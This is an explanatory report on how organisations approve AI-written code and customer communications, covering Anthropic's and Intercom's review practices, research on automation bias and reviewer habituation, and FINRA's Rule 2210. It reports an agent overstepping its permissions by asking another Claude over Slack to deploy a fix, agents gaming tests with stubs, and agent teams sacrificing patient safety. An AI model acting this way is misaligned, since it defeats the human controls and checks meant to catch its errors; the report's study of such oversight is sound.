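The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* first published the figures in March and attributed the rise to the new AI reviewer. Clinton also credits a rule that agents must write a proof that each finding is valid.

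The AI's comments may include false alarms and faults that nobody fixed. Anthropic says engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect, which is encouraging, although a busy engineer might ignore a bad finding without marking it. False alarms can also be convincing. At the software company Honeycomb, an AI reviewer reported a "high-severity race condition" in a cache, but an engineer who knew the code replied that the cache only stored directory names.

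The other main result comes from a retrospective test, in which Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third would have been a real improvement, though the rest would still have reached customers. AI-written code may also fail in different ways from the past bugs used in the test.

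In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers introduced a bug into Claude Code that passed several human and automated reviews as well as the tests, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Their change was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour, but the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. When the company later gave the same change to its AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug with access to the related repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

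Wang also reports that between June and September, Claude Code's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40%. That is good evidence against the fear that lighter human review would quickly ruin the code. It doesn't show that the review process caused the fall, since the models were improving too. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody noticed and faults that the team repaired without undoing the change.

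### How much a sample can catch

Clinton doesn't say how large the human-checked sample is or how often people disagree with the AI's approval.

Suppose AI approves 400 changes in a week, 4 of them are bad, and a person checks 20 drawn at random. The chance that the sample misses all four is

(380 × 379 × 378 × 377) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.81

so the chance of drawing at least one is about 19%. The person also has to recognise it. If she spots a bad change only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 10%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, she would need to check 211 of the 400, which defeats the purpose of sampling.

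Weighting the sample by risk can help a great deal. Suppose the classifier rates 40 of the 400 changes as riskier, and those 40 include three of the four bad ones. If the person checks 15 of the 40 and 5 of the remaining 360, the chance of drawing at least one bad change rises to about 77% with the same 20 reviews.

But the benefit depends on the classifier being right. If all four bad changes are in the group it rates as safe, the weighted sample has only about a 5% chance of including one, which is worse than drawing at random. The same error that let a bad change skip human approval would also make it unlikely to be sampled. A company should therefore draw part of the sample at random from the lowest tier and compare the faults found there with the classifier's ratings.

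Sampling is better at detecting a bad reviewer than at stopping a bad change. If 4 of the 400 approvals each week are bad, a random sample of 20 a week has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them within ten weeks, but by then the company will have approved 40 bad changes. The sample is useful if someone responds to what it finds, for example by moving a folder into a stricter tier or checking earlier approvals of the same kind.

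### Intercom's automatic approvals

Clinton cites Intercom, a customer-service software company, as having similar experience. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves just over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. The AI won't approve large changes, so engineers have a reason to split their work into pieces that are easier to check and undo. Any engineer can still ask for a human review.

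Intercom says downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. But people still approved most changes, so automatic approval can explain at most part of the drop. Smaller changes and better tools may have contributed more.

The company also compares how often it reverted AI-written and human-written code:

| Code | Written by AI | Written by a person |
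|---|---|---|
| Backend (servers and data) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

The differences are striking, but they concern who wrote the code, not who approved it. AI agents are involved in more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people write by hand may be unusually difficult. A fairer test would randomly assign similar small changes to human or AI approval. Intercom reverted none of the more than 100 AI-approved changes in a pilot, but that is too few to rule out rare faults.

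The same problem affects a larger result from the marketing-software company Customer.io. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports 500 AI-approved changes with no production incident. Even if one change in 200 caused an incident, a run of 500 clean ones would still happen about 8% of the time. That uncertainty hardly matters for the text on a help page, but a company would want a much longer record for code that charges customers' cards.

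Intercom also defends automatic approval by noting that people had reviewed and approved the product changes that caused its past outages. Automatic approval should therefore be compared with the hurried human review that actually takes place, rather than with review by a careful expert who has unlimited time.

### Stricter rules for customers

Anthropic's playbook for other companies is more cautious than its own practice.

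| | Advice in the playbook | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | A code owner must approve | Nobody, one person or two, depending on risk |
| Role of the AI reviewer | Reports findings but can't approve | Can approve lower-risk changes |
| Release | A named release manager authorises production releases | Claude Code goes to employees first, then gradually to customers |

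The playbook's opening comparison reserves human review for "regulated and critical code", but its detailed instructions require a code owner's approval for every pull request. A later version from Anthropic keeps the requirement for every pull request and adds that the code owners must be people. GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so a company that only requires one approval might get it from an AI. The later version also tells companies to keep code owners' passwords and keys away from agents and to cancel approvals after new commits. Such commits are common on the Claude Code team, where an agent has often fixed the problems a reviewer found by the time the author gets back, according to Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*.

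Anthropic now also sells customers a system closer to its own. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies. The check reads the policy from the main copy of the code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules it is checked against.

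The playbook lets the agent prepare everything for a release but requires a person to authorise deployment to production. A hook, which is a script that runs before the agent acts, blocks the deployment until then. Anthropic's sample script blocks commands containing the words "deploy" and "production" if a setting called RELEASE_APPROVAL is empty. Any text in that setting would satisfy the check, and a deployment command without both words would bypass it. A company that wants authorisation from a named person would have to connect the script to its real approval records. It should also follow the playbook's advice to withhold production credentials from the agent, so that the script isn't the only barrier.

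Clinton describes an incident that supports this caution. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents and sometimes writes a fix, but has no permission to deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude over Slack, without anyone asking it to, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach.

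Anthropic has good reasons to be stricter with customers than with itself. It has staff who can test each version, builds its own AI reviewers, and can undo most mistakes quickly. Many customers lack these advantages, and some also have to satisfy a regulator. The bookkeeping company could reasonably let AI approve a spelling correction on its website, but it should require a person to approve the £24 price change, because refunds and apologies take longer than a software rollback.

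### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI's advice differs from its practice in a similar way. Its *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* tells customers that engineers can leave the first review to an agent but "own the final review and merge process", and should read the change and understand its implications.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a very different approach by an OpenAI team, a five-month experiment in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of an internal product. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced roughly a million lines of code. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Agents review each other's work and often merge their own pull requests. Few checks can block a merge, because the team finds that waiting loses more time than correcting mistakes later.

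Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less code, and warns other teams not to expect the same results without similar investment. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so a bad change could do only limited damage. The lack of review meant that engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, until they wrote down rules that agents could apply continuously. The team doesn't yet know whether the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

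### Can tests replace reading the code?

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers how to write readable code, announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead he checked their code with tests and quality measures, including mutation testing, in which a tool inserts small faults to see whether the tests detect them. He has since retreated somewhat from this approach, according to *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026).

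Seemann, a programmer who has written extensively about testing, at first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then conceded that reading had never guaranteed it either. People overlook errors, and they read less carefully when they are tired. A test does the same thing every time, and an agent can run thousands. He argues that AI-led development only has to be better than the human process it replaces, and sees no inherent barrier to that.

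The main weakness is that a necessary test may be missing because nobody thought to write it. For the price change, a hundred tests could confirm that new customers pay £24, that the receipt shows the right tax and that the payment page loads. All of them would still pass if the code charged existing customers £24 too soon. Mutation testing wouldn't necessarily reveal the gap, because it measures how well the tests cover the code as written, and that code might not include the exemption. A reviewer who knew about the promise to existing customers might notice, and so might someone who read only the list of tests.

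Agents can also make tests pass in ways that defeat the tests' purpose. OpenAI tells engineers to check AI-written tests thoroughly for shortcuts and stubs (placeholders that don't test anything). Anthropic recommends writing a test before fixing a bug, confirming that the test fails for the expected reason, and then preventing the agent from editing it. Such a test serves the same purpose as the reproducers in the Linux kernel's bug-fixing procedure.

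Tests can therefore replace reading for behaviour that has been precisely stated, provided a person has checked the tests. For the price change, an engineer might reasonably skip most of the 400 lines of code and spend the time on the ten tests that define who pays what. Tests protect less well against an attacker, who can hide a harmful function that does nothing while they run. Security-sensitive code is therefore a good candidate for human reading, which Anthropic still requires for some codebases despite its automated checks.

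### Who is accountable for code nobody read?

Clinton says human accountability is "still central" for code that Claude reviews and merges. The Claude Code team puts it as "You land it, you own it" ("land" means merge). Intercom likewise expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to undo it.

But an engineer can't explain code she has never read without first studying it, and she will probably need Claude's help. Fung's team already asks Claude about a change before asking its author. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody completely understands the codebase. That was probably true of many large programs before AI, but the person who wrote each part usually understood it at the time.

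The engineer can still fairly be held accountable for her decision to merge the code unread. A manager could ask whether she gave the agent a clear task, whether the tests covered the obvious dangers, and whether she watched the release. But if the classifier wrongly marked a billing change as needing no human approval, the manager should question whoever set the classifier's cut-off. A company that copies Anthropic's system therefore needs a named owner for the risk tiers as well as for each change. Without an owner for the tiers, the engineer is in a moral crumple zone, where she is held responsible for a rule she didn't write and a change she wasn't required to read.

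Seemann expects courts to take a simpler view. He imagines a judge telling a developer that the court can't send an LLM to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. For most faults the company would be liable, but Seemann cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where individual developers may have to take the blame.

Any of these inquiries would need a record of who made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that his own company didn't have one. He is the technical lead of a London startup that analyses credit for investment funds. The startup required someone other than a change's author to approve it. Between 3 and 16 October, 263 changes reached the main code under this rule, excluding routine bot updates. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's GitHub account, and GitHub recorded these approvals as his.

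Manji had made some of those decisions himself and told an agent to submit them, but he had left others entirely to agents and kept no record of which were which. Anthropic gives every agent its own identity, which would have separated the agents' approvals from his but would not have shown which approvals he had decided on personally. Manji therefore recommends recording the person who made the decision separately from the account that submitted it.

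## How well people check AI work before approving it

A complete record of who approved a change doesn't show whether that person could have found a fault in it. Most sign-off rules are based on the assumption that a required reviewer will catch errors often enough to justify the delay. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption for decades, first with pilots and more recently with people who review AI-written code.

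### Automation bias in experts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's bad advice without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. A reviewer makes an omission error if an AI's summary of new billing code leaves out existing customers and she doesn't think to check what they will pay.

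Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early research in 2010, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Complacency, the related habit of monitoring a machine too little, appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

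More recent experiments also find that wrong AI advice can mislead experts. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

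Experience clearly helped, which somewhat supports giving risky approvals to senior staff. But the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. The simulated product probably made far more errors than a hospital would accept, so the figures don't predict mistakes in practice. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found the same bias in doctors who used a large language model.

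### What code reviewers say they do

Software reviewers say they are wary of AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, analysed answers from 239 people in 31 countries. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and by emailing people who had reviewed agents' pull requests or worked on established open-source projects. Among the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and almost half had reviewed more than 40.

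Nobody reviewed any code for the study. Respondents answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI:

| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
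| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block the change if they can't settle a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it anyway and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents use tests more for AI-written code than for human-written code, but they are less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve it. This is sensible, since an agent that misunderstands a task can write tests that reflect the same misunderstanding.

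When deciding how far to trust code, 77.9% of respondents considered a human author's track record. For AI-written code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. The size of the change also mattered to more people, 57.7% against 45.0%. To verify difficult logic, 70.9% would ask a human author for clarification, but only half would ask the person who prompted the AI.

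The survey also asked what reviewers would like to receive with a change. A statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change was about twice as popular for AI-written code as for other code (33.9% against 16.3%). The name of a maintenance owner was no more popular (12.6% against 13.8%). Reviewers apparently want someone to vouch that they have understood the code, and naming an owner doesn't show this.

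Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written code. Their actual reviews may be less strict, since they were describing their own behavior in a questionnaire that prompted them to contrast humans with AI.

### What reviewers do on GitHub

Public records suggest that many agent-written changes get little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such changes in repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4% and reviews only by AI agents for another 22.7%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

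Human-written changes often get no more review than agent-written ones. In repositories with both, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. The lack of review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an AI wrote the code. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting, which this method would count as no review.

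About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written changes. A company that counts comments as evidence of careful review would count these instructions too.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written changes by hand and found no round of feedback or reviewer edits in 79.1% of them. People had given feedback on or edited 29 of the 49 changes from GitHub's Copilot, but only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may do more of their checking before they open the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that.

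Whether such a change has had an independent review depends on who counts as its author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that if the agent is the author, the person who prompted it counts as an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common than it was for human-written code. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has sharply declined. Cambridge's rule that whoever runs the agent is the submitter fits the second view, which is safer for a company because someone who misunderstood the refund policy when writing the prompt will probably still misunderstand it when reading the result.

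When people discuss AI-written code in review, the conversation is slightly longer than for human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, reports 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Human-written code averages 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round, and some of it is replies from AI agents.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

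Reviewers approve more of an agent's work as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes in 5.6% of reviews, down from 11.2%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

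Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code would explain both the extra approvals and the missing comments, though nobody measured code quality.

The researchers reply that approval rates followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas better agents should have affected everyone at about the same time. They also found that approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. This evidence helps, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Habituation is probably part of the explanation, but the study can't show how large a part.

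By June 2025, reviewers in these repositories were approving agent-written changes about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones. This is hard to reconcile with the caution people reported in the 2026 survey, even allowing for the different samples and years.

### WhatsApp's 3,000 accepted changes

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of using an AI development system at WhatsApp. Engineers accepted more than 3,000 of its changes. Acceptance rates ranged from 9% to 100% depending on the kind of work, but the lowest and highest rates are based on only four and 15 accepted changes.

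Two kinds of routine repair went to different reviewers and had very different acceptance rates. A dedicated team reviewed changes that replaced an unsafe programming library and accepted 83% of them. Changes to how the Android app opens its screens went to code owners across the company, and only 31% were accepted. Mao and colleagues attribute the low rate to owners ignoring the requests until they lapsed and the system had to create them again.

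The 83% excludes changes that people edited. Reviewers took over another 312 changes and corrected them, mostly for formatting and naming, before accepting them. They accepted about 40% of all 632 changes for the unsafe library exactly as the AI had written them.

A dedicated team therefore got the reviews done, which is useful, but that doesn't show that it found more faults. A high acceptance rate could mean that reviewers checked good code carefully or that they missed faults in bad code. This team also had a reason to approve changes, because it had a target of eliminating the library.

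Mao and colleagues recommend that reviewers take ownership of the AI-written code they approve, with clear ways to escalate or undo risky changes, but they did not measure the effect of such a rule. They found that some reviewers treated AI changes as harmless and assumed no liability for them, even when the description explained what the change did. Others assumed they would be liable for everything that followed.

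The paper also mentions equal bug rates for AI-written and human-written code but gives no figures. It lists the types of failure that reached live systems, including subtle logic errors and unintended side effects, but doesn't count them or link them to particular reviewers, so it can't show whether ownership reduced defects.

### The cost of reviewing other people's AI output

AI has made it easy to ask for a review, but the review still takes someone's time. If a submitter doesn't explain a change, test it or find an owner for it, the reviewer has to. Rahman and colleagues call this leftover work "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can have it if nobody has explained what the change is for.

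Their respondents would generally review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a project-specific reason, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone to answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the change, pass it on or reject it. The same team wrote *Plausible Is Not Enough* and appears to have used the same 239 responses, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

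Projects also seem to be reacting to the burden. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for changes from one-time contributors fell 18% below its expected level. These contributors may have been sending worse code, or maintainers may have lost patience with them.

A long queue can also make each review worse. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when tasks competed for attention, as they do for an approver with forty changes waiting. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. Cambridge and Oxide require submitters to review their own AI-written code first, which moves some of the work back to them.

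### Does naming one person help?

Someone who expects to answer for a decision might check it more carefully. Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability that much of the research concerns people dealing with other people. The experiments with machines have produced conflicting results.

In one flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues held some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the automated system more and made better decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to computerised cockpits, holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more, but the researchers only looked for that pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

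In an experiment closer to an office sign-off, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed an AI's ratings. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings but lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the system had not recognised their degree. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' details.

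All participants received basic instructions. Some also read that similar systems make errors, so they should check all the relevant information. Others read that data-protection law required them to verify the AI's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

People who read about their responsibility felt more responsible, but they checked no more than people given only the basic instructions. People who read about system errors did check more. Participants who opened more of the applicants' details and spent longer on them tended to choose better applicants.

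The students had little at stake, and employees who might have to answer to a boss could react differently. Still, the instruction about responsibility had no detectable effect on checking, and it resembles the sentence in many company policies that makes staff responsible for whatever they approve. People given either instruction were told to verify the AI's work, but only the more effective instruction included a warning that it might be wrong.

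Adding a second person may not help much either. Kupfer and colleagues cite another flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who learned what automation bias was and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. So instructions can reduce the bias, even if Parasuraman and Manzey were right that they can't prevent it.

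None of these experiments tested a named approver of code, text or figures. Naming approvers may make some people more careful, but without other safeguards it can also leave them to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

The evidence for naming a responsible party is clearer for AI agents, though it can't show whether the same holds for staff. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

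In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the researchers could see how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

Teams of agents built programs that missed more sepsis cases than those built by single agents. The gap was about one percentage point with one model and 59 with another, Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to try to fix harm to patients when an agent noticed it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders. Kupfer and colleagues describe a similar effect in people who share a task with a machine.

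Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though results varied across models. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to about 32 points and made it more reliable.

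The pattern was similar but weaker for a program that recommended news articles. All the models came from Anthropic, and agents have no salary or reputation at stake, so a company shouldn't expect the same numbers from its employees. Besides its title, the safety lead had a specific job, checking the whole system, and the power to fix what it found. A company could reasonably try the same with a person, for example by making the billing lead responsible for testing what existing customers will pay and letting her stop the release.

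### Which features of a check have support

*Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions, some of them wrong. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex, but labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written made no detectable difference. Limiting the complexity of each change would probably improve reviewers' accuracy more than labelling its source.

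Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer also helps. In experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged whether defendants were guilty, with deliberately wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were less accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgement. A code reviewer could write down what an existing customer should pay in March before reading the AI's summary and tests.

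*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal inspections Michael Fagan introduced in 1976 found up to 80% of errors before testing began. Reviewers prepared, met in small groups, worked from written checklists and approved nothing until someone had verified the corrections. A later study by Votta found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, so the meeting added little. Few companies could formally inspect every change, but the method might suit billing code.

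Kupfer and colleagues' experiment provides some support for specific warnings. A useful warning for the price change would include a request to look for an overlooked exemption and, if the agent has overlooked exemptions before, a mention of that.

Other popular measures have much less evidence to support them. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor problems but no increase in serious ones. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long run of approvals, which seems sensible, but they haven't tested either measure. The studies here provide no evidence that requiring a tick-box declaration or an additional signature helps reviewers find more faults in AI-written work.

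A company can test its own checks by planting faults, as the researchers did with the mammograms and job applicants. For example, it could put ten known errors into changes on a test copy of its billing system, send the changes through normal approval, and count how many errors the reviewers find. Anthropic already tests its AI reviewers in a similar way. Staff should know that these tests happen. Managers should use the results to compare kinds of check, not to rank people, because reviewers who are ranked will hunt for the planted errors and neglect the rest.

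## US brokers: a named principal approves customer communications

Most of the evidence on how well people check AI work concerns code. For text that customers read, US brokerage firms have a compulsory sign-off rule. Their regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation whose members are the firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves changes to FINRA's rules. FINRA's Rule 2210 governs what firms write to the public. The current communications rules took effect on 4 February 2013, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29*, almost ten years before ChatGPT.

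### Who must approve what

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written communications by audience:

| Class | Audience | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A qualified principal approves it before use, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | Up to 25 retail investors within 30 days | The firm supervises it under written procedures and may review it after sending |
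| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as government bodies and larger retirement plans | A principal reviews it under written procedures, possibly after use |

Anyone who isn't an institutional investor counts as a retail investor, even if they have no account at the firm, so a public web page is normally a retail communication.

A registered principal is a supervisor who holds a FINRA registration for that role, and the registration has to cover the product. FINRA says a principal registered only for investment-company and variable-contract products can't approve an advertisement for a business development company, a fund that lends to businesses. This test is more precise than seniority, the criterion in the rule that Amazon denies introducing.

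Firms don't need advance approval for posts in interactive online forums, or for text, such as a daily comment on the stock market, that makes no financial recommendation and doesn't promote their products or services. They must still supervise both as they would correspondence. The rule applies equally to AI-written and human-written text, so firms don't have to detect AI use to apply it.

### An AI-drafted fund advertisement

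Suppose a marketing assistant at a brokerage asks an AI to write a web advertisement for a mutual fund. The draft says the fund has returned 9% a year for five years and "is on course to do it again". It calls the fund "a safe home for your savings", includes a chart comparing it with three rivals, and doesn't mention charges.

The principal must judge the draft against Rule 2210's content standards. Communications must be fair and balanced and give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts. They can't contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims, or omit a material fact if the omission would mislead. This draft has several problems:

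- "On course to do it again" predicts performance and implies that past returns will recur, and the rule text prohibits both.
- "Safe" gives readers no warning that the fund's price can fall.
- The 9% figure needs the standardised performance figures that SEC rules require beside it, along with the fund's maximum sales charge and annual expenses.
- The chart must disclose all material differences between the funds, such as their objectives and costs.

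The assistant might suggest linking to a page about risk. FINRA allows links to further information, but a link can't correct an advertisement that is misleading on its face.

The chart could also delay publication. A firm that compares a fund with others in a category that isn't generally published must file the advertisement with FINRA at least 10 business days before using it, and must make any changes FINRA specifies before publication. Three hand-picked rivals probably count as such a category. The principal replaces the chart with one that shows only the fund's own returns, corrects the other faults and approves the final version.

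The firm must keep a copy of the advertisement, the dates of first and last use, the principal's name and the approval date. It must also record the source of any statistical table, chart, graph or other illustration. Because the advertisement promotes a specific mutual fund, the firm files it with FINRA within 10 business days of first use, giving the principal's name, title and registration number. FINRA's staff then reply by letter on whether the advertisement meets the standards. Reviews took 15 business days on average in 2025, so an advertisement filed on the last permitted day could run for five weeks before the letter arrives.

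The principal should be able to explain why the advertisement is balanced, what supports each claim and why nothing important is missing. But the firm's record might not help her much. It has to include a source for the chart but not for "9% a year" in a sentence, although that claim needs a sound basis too. The rule also doesn't require a note of what she checked, so her name, the date and the source could all be correct even if she never compared the chart with the data. A list of verified figures would fill both gaps.

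Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reported on 26 October that the SEC had approved amendments to the ban on projections that would soon let brokers share targeted returns. The AI's casual prediction would probably still break the rules, because it has no stated basis and exaggerated claims are banned separately.

### What FINRA has said about AI

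FINRA said in May 2024 that a firm is as responsible for text an AI wrote as for text an employee wrote. The same standards, supervision duties and record-keeping rules apply to both.

In its 2026 oversight report, which contains both observations and suggestions, FINRA (2025) observed that firms had started using generative AI mainly to make internal work more efficient, most commonly by summarising documents and extracting information from them. Its findings on customer communications concern other problems, including unreviewed posts by paid influencers and misleading promotions in mobile apps. The report's sections on AI and communications don't name any enforcement action over AI-written copy. This is consistent with firms using AI mostly for internal work, but such cases may still exist.

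FINRA suggests that firms test AI tools for accuracy and reliability, store prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check the output for errors. It also lists three "effective practices" for AI and customer communications: making sure AI-written text follows the rules, supervising chatbots and keeping records of their conversations, and describing AI-based products accurately, including their risks. FINRA defines effective practices as things it has seen some firms do, but these three mostly restate existing duties, and the report doesn't include any results from firms that follow them. The report creates no new legal requirements.

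The next edition came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warns that AI agents can go beyond their intended task and compound their own errors. Its suggestions include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. For advertising, narrow access could sensibly mean that an agent can draft copy but not publish it, so that it can't bypass the principal.

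### Chatbots and supervision after the event

A principal can't approve each chatbot reply in advance without making the customer wait. If a chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day and each reply takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 67 hours a day.

Classifying a reply is also hard. According to FINRA, the class depends on the nature of the messages and the number of people who receive them. A reply to one customer looks like correspondence. But if 30 customers ask about the fund in the same month and all receive the same promotional paragraph, that paragraph looks like a retail communication that a principal should have approved. If the chatbot words each reply differently, FINRA's answer doesn't settle whether the replies are 30 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that firms find the approval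 rule hard to apply to AI-written text, and that the speed and volume of such text make it harder.

Firms may send correspondence without reviewing all of it first, but they must then train their staff in the firm's procedures, document the training, monitor messages and follow up on problems. For a chatbot, a firm could store every conversation, have a person read a sample, and search the rest for words such as "guaranteed". The training requirement is harder to apply to a chatbot because it was designed for employees. The closest equivalent is to correct the chatbot's instructions and test it again.

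In its 2026 report, FINRA found firms that had reviewed inadequate samples of electronic messages or had not reviewed messages in the non-English languages they did business in. A firm whose chatbot answers in Spanish needs a reviewer who reads Spanish. *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* adds that AI can't review messages the firm never captured, and that capturing them across many platforms is expensive.

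Even good monitoring will find some mistakes only after customers have acted on them. If the chatbot tells a customer on Monday that a fund is safe and she buys it, a review on Friday helps her only if the firm traces her and puts the mistake right. A firm should therefore do what it can before launch. A principal could approve the facts about each fund that the chatbot draws on, and staff could test it with several hundred likely questions, including attempts to make it predict a fund's performance.

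When no principal has approved a retail communication in advance, the record-keeping rule requires the firm to record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. FINRA doesn't explain in its chatbot guidance whose name to record for a chatbot's messages. The person who runs the chatbot seems the best choice, much as Cambridge treats whoever runs an agent as the submitter.

### The proposal to stop approving everything in advance

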